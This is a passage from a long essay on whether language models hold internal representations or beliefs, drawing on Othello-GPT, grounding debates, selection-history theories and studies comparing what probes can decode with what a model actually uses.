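and has to get a positive result for black discs and a negative one for white discs. For the two black cases, w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b must both be positive, so their sum, 2b, is positive. For the two white cases, w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b must both be negative, so 2b is negative. No probe can satisfy both conditions. But if the probe only has to separate "mine" from "yours", w₁ = 1 with the other numbers at zero is enough. With these labels, the researchers could also flip a square simply by adding a direction to the activation.

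"Black" and "mine" carry the same information to anyone who knows whose turn it is. But which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, so the later layers need "mine". A theory of content like Millikan's, which bases a state's content on how other parts of the system use it, therefore explains why we should describe the content as "mine" rather than "black".

The network also uses rules of thumb, and later work has given other reasons to doubt that its representation of the board is unified. Vafa and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test. If two different lists of moves lead to the same position with the same player to move, a network with a coherent model should allow the same continuations after both. They found that networks that do well on ordinary tests can vary greatly in coherence. Millière and Buckner add that nobody has shown that Othello-GPT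 uses its board representation to simulate possible futures, so it may only have learned which moves go with which positions. Neither criticism undermines the evidence from the edits, but both suggest that the representation is less consistent and less flexible than the phrase "world model" implies.

It is less clear what Othello-GPT shows about whether models represent real places such as Paris. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the rules of Othello are essentially a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. Software generated the games, so there was no physical board or discs for the network to represent, only the positions that the rules define. The moves fully determine those positions, and the training data contained no mistaken or dishonest lists of moves. Texts about Paris, by contrast, leave most facts about the city undetermined and get others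 wrong. The experiment therefore refutes the general claim that predicting tokens can only teach a network which tokens follow which, but it leaves open whether a model trained on human writing represents the facts people write about or only the patterns in their writing.

Models of ordinary language provide less direct evidence. Williams discusses a study in which Merullo and colleagues (2024) gave a model prompts that asked for capitals and isolated a vector that certain layers add when the model goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in prompts about China and Somalia favoured "Beijing" and "Mogadishu" respectively. This suggests that processing in the model depends on a relation between activations, as a structural theory requires. But the edit often only raised the right capital in the model's ranking, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. The result also fits both hypotheses,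 because the same vector could link countries with their capitals or words with the words that usually answer such questions.

### The octopus and two replies

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model could not learn meaning from text alone, no matter how much text it was given. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the word with the fruit.

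Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. They therefore consider an octopus that is never detected, and ask whether its messages would mean anything in themselves. The octopus seems to lack what they call referential grounding, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing it represents. They distinguish this from sensorimotor grounding, which links a word to sights, sounds and movements. A camera wouldn't provide referential grounding by itself. It would connect the word "coconut" to an internal image, but we would still have to explain what makes the image about coconuts.

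One reply draws on externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to someone because a chain of uses leads back to when that person was named. You can refer to Cicero even if you know only that he was a Roman, or if most of what you believe about him is false. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that a model's words could refer in the same way, as long as the model counts as part of a linguistic community whose uses of those words lead back to things in the world. On this view, the octopus's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts.

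In Kripke's account, a speaker must also intend to use the name as the person she learned it from did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe two attempts to avoid this problem. Koch (2025) argues that models are built to continue the patterns in their training data, and that this preserves reference as an intention would. Pepp (2025) argues that mechanical repetition is enough.

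Even if one of them is right, the reply applies to the words a model produces, and not necessarily to its activations. A photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare, but nothing inside the photocopier represents him. The chain of uses gives an activation an indirect causal link to Paris, but to show that the activation represents Paris, we would also have to explain how it differs from a moving part in the photocopier.

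Piantadosi and Hill (2022) give an internalist reply that does not rely on reference. They argue that a concept's meaning comes from its role in relation to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. A model could learn that perpetual motion machines would need no fuel, and that Paris is a city, without contact with either.

This theory explains how states might have something like meaning, but less clearly how they can be true or false. If only relations within the model matter, its network of concepts would fit any world with the same pattern of relations equally well. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that human concepts get their roles partly from perception, action and social norms, so learning the relations between words needn't give a model the same concepts. Block, who developed this kind of theory, also required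 the roles to connect what a system perceives with what it does.

An experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022) suggests that a model might need only a few connections between words and what they refer to in order to work out the rest. They gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros with a single 1, along with answers giving the 1's position. After examples of only northerly and easterly directions, the model could also name southerly and westerly ones. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the grids, so that the words no longer had their usual directions. GPT-3 had learned from text how the directions relate to each other, and a handful of examples let it apply all of those relations to the grids. But the grids were text too, so the experiment shows that the relations are easy to anchor, not that they were already about north and south.

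### The challenge from selection history

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a theory of selection can supply what these replies leave out. On their account, a state is grounded only if it carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain, and some process such as evolution or training selected it because carrying that information helped. They argue that states in models fine-tuned on human ratings can meet both conditions.

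*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, concludes that activations in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together) rather than the world. It argues that fine-tuning then redirects these activations towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of a model's answers.

In one of Williams's examples, Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. The internal state behind that answer is now false if it represents the capital of Poland, but still accurate if it represents which word usually follows "the capital of Poland is" or what people believe the capital to be.

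On a selection theory, the reasoning behind the challenge would go roughly like this:

1. A state represents something only if a process selected it for tracking that thing.
2. Pretraining selects states for helping to predict text.
3. They help by tracking which words go together.
4. So the states of a pretrained model represent which words go together.

Evolution favours some members of a population over others, while gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights of a single network. One could therefore object that pretraining isn't selection. But Shea counts learning from feedback among the processes that can give a state a function, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents his theory as a way to keep the selection view without many of its evolutionary commitments. If a child's learning counts, it would be odd to exclude gradient descent just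 because it doesn't make copies of the network.

The harder question is what gradient descent selects for. In pretraining, each step pushes the score of every token i in proportion to

y_i − p_i

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token, and y_i is 1 for the token that came next in the text and 0 for all others. Suppose a text says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model had given "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2. The step pushes the score for "Sydney" up by an amount proportional to 0.8 and the score for "Canberra" down by an amount proportional to 0.7. Where the capital actually is makes no difference. If two worlds had different facts but exactly the same texts, the same training run would produce the same network in both.

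A frog sees flies only through the image on its retina, much as a model has access to Paris only through text. But a frog that swallows a pellet painted to look like a fly gets no food. Its ancestors survived by eating flies, and the image helped them only as a sign of a fly. In pretraining, by contrast, text is both the model's evidence about the world and what the model is scored on predicting. This difference seems to be the best argument for the second premise.

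The third premise doesn't follow, because keeping track of facts, such as a train's arrival time, can help a model predict text. Williams gives the example of predicting text in the style of someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from a country's actual capital and then work out what mistake such a person would make. It could also go straight from the country's name to the likely word. Both methods can receive the same reward, but if training settles on the first, it selects an internal state because that state tracks the capital.

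A defender of the challenge can reply that the state still tracks a very broad pattern in text, because it would have been just as useful if the facts had been different but the texts the same. Shea's own discussion of the frog gives this reply some support. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit lasted because these were usually food, so catching food is the frog's task. By the same test, the task of a pretrained model as a whole is to predict text. Williams accepts this but denies that it settles the content of every state inside the model. He seems right, so the premises about selection history show only that pretraining needn't produce states about the world.

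There is a similar dispute about fine-tuning. Like Hofweber and colleagues, Williams thinks truth helps to shape a model when people rate its answers. The ICML paper's conclusion instead attributes this influence to the raters' beliefs, which may be false. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, also argues that a model's connection to the world comes from its raters. He thinks the selection theory became credible by explaining animals that feed and flee, and loses that credibility when applied to systems selected for acceptable language.

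But learning from people's beliefs doesn't obviously make a model's states about those beliefs rather than about the world. Children learn much of what they know about distant cities from teachers who reward them for saying what the teachers believe, and we still take the children's beliefs to be about the cities. A critic could fairly reply that children already have concepts of places from walking around in them, but that objection is no longer about the reward. Where software checks the answers, as it can for much computer code, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The case for world-directed content is therefore stronger for states that track the contents of files or the behaviour of programs than for the Paris activation.

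*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes an alternative to functions that come from a system's causal past. The usual argument against relying on this history is the case of Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. He has no history of selection, so the standard theory implies that his states represent nothing, even though he behaves just as the person would. A file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights would raise the same problem.

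The ICML paper argues instead that a system can understand the world without having states that are about the world. Even if this is true of understanding, it doesn't help much with belief, because someone whose states were only about what people write wouldn't believe that Paris is the capital of France.

### Evidence that could separate the two

A model that gives the right answer where people often make a mistake may still represent only text. If Sydney appears near "Australia" more often than Canberra does, a model that tracked only simple counts of neighbouring words would name Sydney as the capital. But many texts also explain that Canberra is the capital and that people often get this wrong, so a model that tracked richer patterns in text could answer correctly. The hypothesis that a model represents only text therefore has to specify which patterns the model tracks. If those patterns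 include everything that influences what well-informed people write, experiments are unlikely to distinguish this hypothesis from the hypothesis that the model represents the world.

Williams proposes an experiment for testing hypotheses that are specific enough. Researchers would choose cases where the facts and the text statistics diverge, such as Australia and Sydney or Nigeria and Lagos. They would then adjust the activations in one layer to match either the real relations between countries and capitals or the statistical relations between the words. If the model uses the real relations, matching them should improve its performance more than matching the statistical ones in at least one layer. Performance means giving higher probabilities to what people write across many contexts for a pretrained model, and giving true answers for a model that raters have trained to be accurate.

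Chen and colleagues (2023) trained probes to recover the coordinates of cities from the activations of two early models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When they pushed the activations away from a city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country. Pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that both models were only pretrained, so the researchers should have measured whether the answers were probable, not whether they were true. They also didn't test the rival hypothesis, that the activations represent only text, by disturbing the activations' match with patterns in the text.

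Errors could provide another kind of evidence. Millière and Buckner illustrate a test for misrepresentation with a model that gives a singular subject a plural verb. If a probe classifies the activation as plural, and shifting it to singular corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject's number. Researchers could run the same test on a model that names the wrong capital. This would show that the answer came from a mistaken state, but the mistake might be about the capital or about the expected word.

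Researchers could separate these possibilities by combining the test with Williams's bad geographer. A model would continue one text by someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and another by someone who knows it is Canberra. If the model's state for the capital is Canberra in both cases, and only later processing changes the answer to "Sydney", the state doesn't just represent what the writer will say. It could still represent what most informed people believe. Ruling that out would require cases where informed opinion is wrong and the model has other evidence, such as measurements in its prompt that contradict the textbooks. If the state followed the measurements while the model still correctly predicted what the textbooks would say, it would be hard to argue that the state represents only what people write.

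## What it means for a representation to be used

An internal state can match the facts perfectly and still make no difference to a network's output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs their total. If we call the numbers i, j and k, its three hidden units hold

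- i + j
- i + j + k
- k

The output multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results, so only the middle unit counts.

Given the inputs i = 2, j = 3 and k = 4, the hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe for i + j only has to copy the value of the first unit, and it is never wrong. A researcher who trained this probe might conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. But if we set the i + j unit to 100, the output is 0 × 100 + 1 × 9 + 0 × 4, which is still 9.

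To catch this mistake, Geiger and colleagues copy a state from one run into another. Suppose the network is adding 1, 2 and 3, and we replace the value of its i + j unit with 9, the value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the network used i + j as a step, it would now output 9 + 3 = 12, but it still outputs 6.

Use is the only one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for a belief-like state that probes cannot test. Researchers have tried to get closer to testing it by measuring information more carefully.

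### Why information is not use

The usual measure of how much a state R tells us about a property Z is their mutual information:

I(R;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|R)

H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which measures our uncertainty about Z before we look at R. In bits, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible values of Z, where p is the probability of each value. H(Z|R) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know R. Suppose Z is whether a statement is true, and half the statements in a collection are true, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Suppose also that R is an activation that is high for half the statements, 90% of which are true, and low for the rest, 10% of which are true. Then H(Z|R) is about 0.47 bits, and the activation carries about 0.53 bits of information about truth.

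If all inputs to the adding network are equally likely, the entropy of i + j is about 4.03 bits. The i + j unit removes all of this uncertainty, so its mutual information with the sum is as high as possible, although the unit has no effect on the output. Mutual information is also the same in both directions. As Yetman notes, if one variable carries information about another, the second also carries information about the first.

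Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise a more general problem. A theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that no calculation can add information. For any function f,

I(f(X);Z) ≤ I(X;Z)

A model calculates its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about any property than the text does. They almost certainly don't contain less, because two different texts will almost never produce the same activations. In principle, someone could therefore recover the text from the activations.

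Mutual information is nearly useless for finding out whether a model represents truth. Given the facts about Australia, the words "The capital of Australia is Sydney" already determine that the statement is false. The text therefore has as much mutual information with truth as anything could have, and by the same reasoning, so do the activations of an untrained network with random weights. A large enough probe that had learned some geography could use either one to classify the statement as false.

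Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. The number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but most people who see it don't know them. A state that merely copies 8,051 has the same mutual information with the factors as a state that lists them.

Real probes learn from limited data, so they partly measure how hard the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with fixed word vectors as sources of information about parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory, the activations must contain at least as much of this information as the word vectors, but in six of the languages the probes recovered the same amount or less from the activations. Researchers have proposed two ways to account for this difficulty of extraction.

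John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the control task in 2019. They gave every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels follow no pattern, a probe can only do well by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, and may have learned much of the task itself rather than reading the answer from the model's activations. A probe that scores 93% and 60% has a selectivity of 33 points, so its accuracy is better evidence about the model.

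Pimentel and colleagues object that memorisation is a normal part of knowing a language, so it is odd to prefer probes that are bad at it. They add that a control task gives each word a single label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. Even without these problems, selectivity couldn't show that a network uses what the probe finds. For example, the probe for i + j copies a number and can't memorise anything, so a control task would give no reason to distrust it.

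The other proposal is usable information, from a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues. It measures uncertainty for a limited set of decoders, such as all linear probes, instead of for an ideal observer, so H(Z|R) becomes the lowest average uncertainty that any decoder in the set can achieve. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network computes. Suppose a network stores two facts about an Othello disc, each as +1 or −1: whether it belongs to the player to move, and whether that player is black. Together they determine the disc's colour, so if all four combinations are equally common, they carry 1 bit of information about it. But no linear probe can do better than guess the colour from them, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the network multiplies the two numbers, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

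An increase in usable information therefore suggests that the network has partly computed the answer, but it doesn't show that later computation depends on the result. For example, the network doesn't use the i + j unit's information, even though the simplest decoder could.

### Harding's criteria and Yetman's conditions

Two philosophers have tried to say what a state needs besides information. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria, and Yetman gives four conditions. They overlap a good deal:

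| Question | Harding | Yetman |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information there? | **Information:** the activations carry information about a property | **Information:** the state carries information about a feature |
| Can the system get at it? | No separate criterion | **Exploitability:** the system's behaviour can depend on the state in a way that fits its content |
| Does it make a difference? | **Use:** the system uses the information to perform a particular task | **Behaviour:** exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature. **Role:** the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour |
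| Must error be possible? | **Misrepresentation:** yes | No |

Harding calls her criteria building blocks for a theory of representation. Yetman thinks his conditions are enough for representation but takes no position on whether they are all necessary.

Harding tests whether a model uses the information an activation carries about a property by reducing that information, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the output gets worse. In one of her examples, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If it does so because it represents "man" as singular, removing the information about number should make the two verbs about equally likely. Because nobody knows how the later layers read this information, Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. A suitable edit must make every plausible probe for number less certain, while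 probes for other properties keep giving roughly the same answers.

Yetman also uses probes as stand-ins, but he claims too much for them. He compares probing to a scavenger hunt: if a child can follow the clues, so can an adult, and if a small probe can decode some information, a large network can exploit it. This assumes that the network has access to whatever the probe can decode. The simplest possible probe decodes i + j from the adding network, but the network can't exploit it because the unit's connection to the output has a weight of zero. Yetman says elsewhere that finding out whether a system can exploit information will probably take interventions, and the adding network shows that he is right.

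**Relativity to a task.** On Harding's account, activations represent a property relative to a task, such as choosing the right verb. Her practical reason is that every experiment tests a model on some particular task. Yetman objects that defining representations this way makes them explain too little. Having a map of Toronto helps to explain how you get from the station to a shopping centre, but also how you get between any other two places in the city.

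Yetman and Harding disagree less than they seem to. Yetman's "robust" behaviour is also relative to a range of situations, as his discussion of BERT's shortcut with shared words showed, and Harding could choose a very broad task. But the breadth matters for belief. If saying that a woman believes Paris is the capital of France explained her quiz answers but not her letters, travel plans or arguments, we would doubt that she believes it.

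**The possibility of error.** Harding requires that a state be able to misrepresent because we want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. She can test this by correcting the activation and seeing whether BERT's judgement improves, much as in Millière and Buckner's test with the plural verb. If the activations carried no information about parts of speech, there would be no misrepresentation to correct.

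Yetman replies that misrepresentation and failure don't reliably occur together. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will keep getting lost. Another driver, whose map is wrong about everything except the highways, will find her way if she stays on them. He concludes that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and needn't be among the conditions.

His examples show that a false representation can be harmless, but they don't show that a representation could be incapable of being false, since the map that is wrong about the side streets is still wrong. Harding herself says in a later version of her paper that misrepresentation typically, but not always, makes performance worse. So we can keep the requirement, at least for belief, because a belief has to be capable of being mistaken.

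Yetman's objection is a more serious problem for the test. The model described earlier names Australia's capital correctly only because it represents Canberra as the largest city and the largest city as the capital. If researchers correct only the state for the largest city, the model will answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital, and Harding's test will count the false state as accurate. The test works better if researchers also ask which Australian city is the largest, because the same correction improves that answer. A test for error in a belief-like state therefore has to cover more than one task.

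### Four grades of use

Neither philosopher says how much use a belief requires. Suppose researchers have found a state in a model that seems to represent the claim that the Louvre is closed on Tuesdays.

In the weakest sense, a state is used if changing it changes something in the output. The i + j unit doesn't meet this standard, but almost any activation in a language model would.

The evidence that a model uses a representation is stronger when the effect of changing it fits its content. For example, researchers might edit a state to represent Monday instead of Tuesday, and the model then answers "Monday" when asked which day the museum closes. Similarly, Yetman says that removing a state that encodes parts of speech should impair grammar, not the ability to tell dogs from horses. But an effect can also fit just because the state encodes the word the model is about to output. Zahedi and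 colleagues' edits at the last token may have worked this way.

Effects across many tasks are better evidence. If the state represents the closing day, the same edit should change several quite different answers:

- Whether a visitor can see the Mona Lisa on a Tuesday should change from no to yes.
- The best day to repaint the galleries should change from Tuesday to Monday.
- A plan for a week in Paris should move the Louvre away from Monday if it was there before.
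- Code for the museum's website should hide the ticket button on Mondays.

The edit shouldn't change the model's answer about when the Musée d'Orsay is closed. If the state only encoded a word the model was about to output, editing it couldn't have all these effects, because the right answer is "yes" in one case and "Monday" in another. The model might still have learned a separate link from the state to each familiar kind of question. It would then fail when a question required it to combine the claim with new information in the prompt.

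The strongest kind of use is combination with other claims to reach a new conclusion. Suppose the prompt mentions that Ben has one day in Paris, a Tuesday, and asks whether he can visit the Louvre. Neither the museum's closing day nor Ben's day settles this alone. Researchers could edit the state for either day, or both, and if the model combines them, its answers should be:

| | Ben's day is Tuesday | Ben's day is Monday |
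|---|---|---|
| **Louvre closed on Tuesday** | No | Yes |
| **Louvre closed on Monday** | Yes | No |

Moving the closing day from Tuesday to Monday changes the model's answer from "no" to "yes" if Ben comes on Tuesday, and from "yes" to "no" if he comes on Monday. A state that always pushed the model towards the same answer couldn't do both, for the same reason that a linear probe couldn't pick out the black discs. So the model must combine the two states somewhere. Similarly, in Geiger and colleagues' copying test on addition, copying in a 9 produces 12 only if the network adds it to the 3 that was already there.

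Belief seems to require this strongest kind of use. A woman who believes that the Louvre is closed on Tuesdays can use that belief to plan Ben's visit, arrange a school trip or work out which day would suit a burglar, even if she has never thought about any of these before. What the belief should lead her to say each time depends on what else she believes and wants, and there are too many such situations for her to have learned a separate response to each. If she says "Tuesday" in a quiz but shows no sign of the belief when she plans Ben's visit, or anyone else's, she has probably only memorised an answer.

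People sometimes fail to connect their beliefs. Someone might know that the Louvre is closed on Tuesdays and that Ben is coming on a Tuesday, and still tell him to go there. So a state can count as a belief even if it doesn't always combine with other relevant beliefs, as long as it does so fairly often and without much prompting. A state can also meet this requirement to different degrees, as the comparison of the thermostat with Othello-GPT suggested. A state in a language model that combines with only a few other claims is a proto-belief, and it gets closer to full belief as the range of claims grows.

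Models that write out their reasoning complicate the test. A model may write that the Louvre is closed on Tuesdays, then that Ben is coming on a Tuesday, and then that he can't visit. The internal state that represents the closing day only had to produce the first sentence, and the rest can follow from the text. The model is still combining facts, as people do with pencil and paper, but editing that state after the first sentence is written may not change the answer. Researchers should therefore edit the state before the model writes anything, or ask for an answer without written reasoning.

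### How intervention tests mislead

Even a well-chosen edit can give the wrong result. Suppose a network stores the total i + j + k in two units and outputs whichever value is larger. For 2, 3 and 4, both units hold 9. If we set either unit to 0, the output is still 9, and we might conclude that the network uses neither. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at once, though either would have been enough.

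He points out that with a language model, unlike a house, we can rerun the same event without one of the causes. This helps, but one rerun isn't enough. If the house still burns without the lightning, the lightning may have been one of two sufficient causes, or it may have missed the house. To show that both causes mattered, researchers also have to remove them together. This soon becomes impractical when a representation could have many copies. Gemma-3-4B-it produced 170 activations for the five tokens about France, which form 14,365 pairs and about 10^51 combinations in all. Such copies are plausible because some training methods switch off units at random so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them.

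A network may also have a back-up mechanism that compensates for the edit in later layers. Harding suggests checking for this one layer at a time. Researchers can multiply the activation at each later layer by the model's final matrix, as if that layer were the last, and see which words come out as most likely. If the edit changes the most likely word at the next layer but the original word returns a few layers later, the network has compensated for the edit.

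Removing information completely is also difficult. One method is to train a linear probe for a property, remove the direction it finds, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that a non-linear probe may still recover the property. The model's later layers may then be able to recover it too, so an unchanged output doesn't show that the model did not use the information.

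Errors can also make an unused state look used. Many properties share the same activation, so an edit for one can damage another. Suppose an activation h is (2, 1), the direction (1, 0) encodes whether a noun is singular, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) encodes something about sentence structure. The dot product of h with the structure direction is 2. If we remove the singular direction, h becomes (0, 1), and the dot product falls to 0.8. If the model then chooses the wrong verb, the cause may be the lost information about number or the damaged information about sentence structure. A space of 2,560 dimensions has room for at most 2,560 directions at right angles to each other, so if a model encodes more properties than that, some must overlap.

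Harding's remedy is to check that probes for other properties give about the same answers after the edit as before. No one can check every property, so she suggests checking those that could plausibly explain the model's behaviour, and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. When two properties nearly always occur together in the training data, it may be impossible to change one without the other. She thinks there may then be no fact about which of the two the activation represents.

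An edit can also produce an activation that never occurs in normal use. The sum of two digits is at most 18, so the adding network never sets its i + j unit to 100. Our edit to that value didn't mislead us because nothing depended on the unit. But suppose the network added an extra amount to its output whenever the unit exceeded 50. Setting the unit to 100 would then change the output, and we would conclude that the network uses i + j, although the unit makes no difference for any input the network can receive.

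Copying activations from other runs avoids such extreme values. If we copy in a 9 from a run on 4, 5 and 6, the output of this version doesn't change, which is the right result. But a copied activation also brings in everything else it encodes. To change only one property, researchers need two texts that differ in nothing else, and these are hard to find outside simple cases like "he" and "she". They also have to assume that the model represented the property correctly in the text they copied from. Copying can also still produce a combination of states that never otherwise occurs, since no network that adds correctly would hold a 9 for the sum of 1 and 2.

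Testing whether a model combines two claims partly guards against these false positives. An edit that damages other properties, or creates an activation the model would never produce on its own, might turn "no" into "yes" or make the answers random. Such an edit is unlikely to turn "no" into "yes" when Ben comes on Tuesday, turn "yes" into "no" when he comes on Monday, and leave the answers about the Musée d'Orsay unchanged. But a test of combination needs two successful edits instead of one, and a surviving copy of either original claim can make the model fail, so failure is only weak evidence that the model doesn't combine the claims.

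## Experiments that compare what is decodable with what is used

Experiments that follow a probe with an edit date back to amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They removed the information that a probe had found in a model's activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. As Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Decodability is Not Causality*, how accurately a probe recovers a property need not match how much the model's task depends on it.

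Experiments of this kind give stronger evidence of belief when they show that the model combines the decodable information with other claims than when they show only that the information affects the output.

### Right in the activations, wrong in the answer

A model can give a wrong answer while a probe finds the right one in its activations. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues produced such errors with simple prompts in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026). One line sets KEY1 to "apple", a later line sets KEY2 to "banana", and the prompt ends by asking for KEY1, with filler text between the lines. The right answer is one of about 50 words, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

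With 256 tokens of filler, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B answered only 20% of 800 prompts correctly. In 64% of its errors, it named the wrong one of the 50 words. On these errors, a linear probe on the final-layer activation recovered the right word with 0.739 accuracy. A probe on the input embeddings did no better than guessing, and one halfway up the network reached only 0.083. The final-layer result was the highest of four. The others were 0.390 with 512 tokens of filler, and 0.354 and 0.124 in a harder task, where the prompt gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first.

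Karim and colleagues describe the right word as present but not used. They measure use by the model's choice among the 50 words:

efficiency = I(V;Y) / I(V;H)

Here V is the right word, Y is the candidate the model ranks highest, and H is its final-layer activation. If a probe can get much more information about V from H than Y contains, they conclude that the model is failing to use information it has.

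Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a small counterexample. Suppose the right word is "apple" half the time and "banana" the other half, and the activation is a single number, 0 for apple and 1 for banana. The model always gives "apple" a score of 0, and it gives "banana" the activation minus 2:

| Right word | Activation | Score for "apple" | Score for "banana" | Model's answer |
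|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0 | 0 | −2 | apple |
| banana | 1 | 0 | −1 | apple |

The model always answers "apple", so its answer carries no information and its efficiency is zero. On every error, a probe on the activation would give the right word. The model's score for "banana" would also identify the right word, because it is −1 exactly when "banana" is right. The probability of "banana" rises from 0.12 to 0.27 in those cases. The model therefore uses the activation in the right direction, but too weakly to change its answer.

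In a real transformer, only a rescaling and a matrix multiplication separate the final activation from the scores. The matrix produces far more scores than the activation has numbers, so someone with all the scores could in principle recover the activation, except for what the rescaling removed. Qwen's errors therefore show only that another word, often a more recent one, outscored the right one, not that the information failed to reach the scores.

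Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested whether the scores of the candidate words alone keep the information about the correct answer that is in the final activation. They gave Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, prompts that pair six names with tasks and then ask for one person's task. They trained one decoder on the final activation and another on the scores of the 25 possible tasks. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, neither decoder was detectably better. But the decoders were right on only 14% and 18% of these errors, about as often as picking one of the six tasks in the prompt at random (17%), so this comparison could easily have missed a difference.

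Ravulapalli and Chadha learned more by editing activations. At a layer where the probe worked well, they pushed the activation away from the task the model had chosen and towards the one the probe had picked. This fixed 174 of 271 errors in the fully trained model, while edits of the same size in a random direction fixed 21. The later layers can therefore respond to the probe's direction in a way that fits the task it represents, though Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the unedited model may not use it.

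Karim and colleagues also fixed errors by restating the right pairing every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. But it changes the prompt, so we learn little from it about what the state was doing in the original run.

### Readable at one layer, effective at another

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied a user's expertise, which a model has to infer. They had Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, play both sides of 28 conversations about planning a research project. They told it to play each speaker as a high-school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor, without mentioning credentials.

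Okamoto and Sarti recorded the activation at the last token before each reply and trained probes to identify the partner's level. Accuracy peaked at 0.79 at layer 8. Guessing would give 0.25, and a classifier given only surface features, such as sentence length and hedging words, reached 0.32. By layer 40, the probes' accuracy was close to that of guessing.

They then took 48 pairs of conversations in which the partner's level differed. At one layer, they added the difference between the two activations to the activation from one of the conversations. They measured the effect with a probe at the last layer:

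E = (p_edited − p_original) / (p_other − p_original)

Each p is the probe's confidence that the partner has the level from the other conversation. If the probe's confidence that the partner is a professor is 0.2 in the original run, 0.8 in the other conversation and 0.74 after the edit, then E is (0.74 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 0.9. In the experiment, E was 0.01 at layer 8, where the probe had worked best, and 0.86 at layer 36. Random vectors of the same length produced no comparable rise.

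Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the model represents its partner's expertise well before acting on it. Their edit doesn't isolate expertise, however. If h_A is the original activation and h_B is the one from the other conversation, adding the difference gives

h_A + (h_B − h_A) = h_B

which is simply the other conversation's activation. The model had generated the two conversations separately, so h_B also contains everything else about the other one. Near the top of the network, replacing the whole activation is bound to make the final activation resemble the other conversation's. Near the bottom, the layers above can still use attention to draw on the original conversation, so the replacement matters little. We would expect this pattern for almost any property. Zahedi and colleagues found its counterpart at the country's position, where copying in Japan stopped working once the model had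 passed on the information about Russia.

The effect on the model's output is also unclear. Edits in the later layers replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but the divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the edits was only about 10⁻⁸. Both figures could be right if nearly all the probability was on one token and the changes were among very unlikely tokens. The experiment shows at most that the whole activation affects the output, which is the weakest kind of use. It doesn't show that information about expertise in particular affects the output.

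A state can also have a strong influence even though a probe finds little in it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black squares and rectangles on a grid. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Its answer comes from one extra position, called the CLS token.

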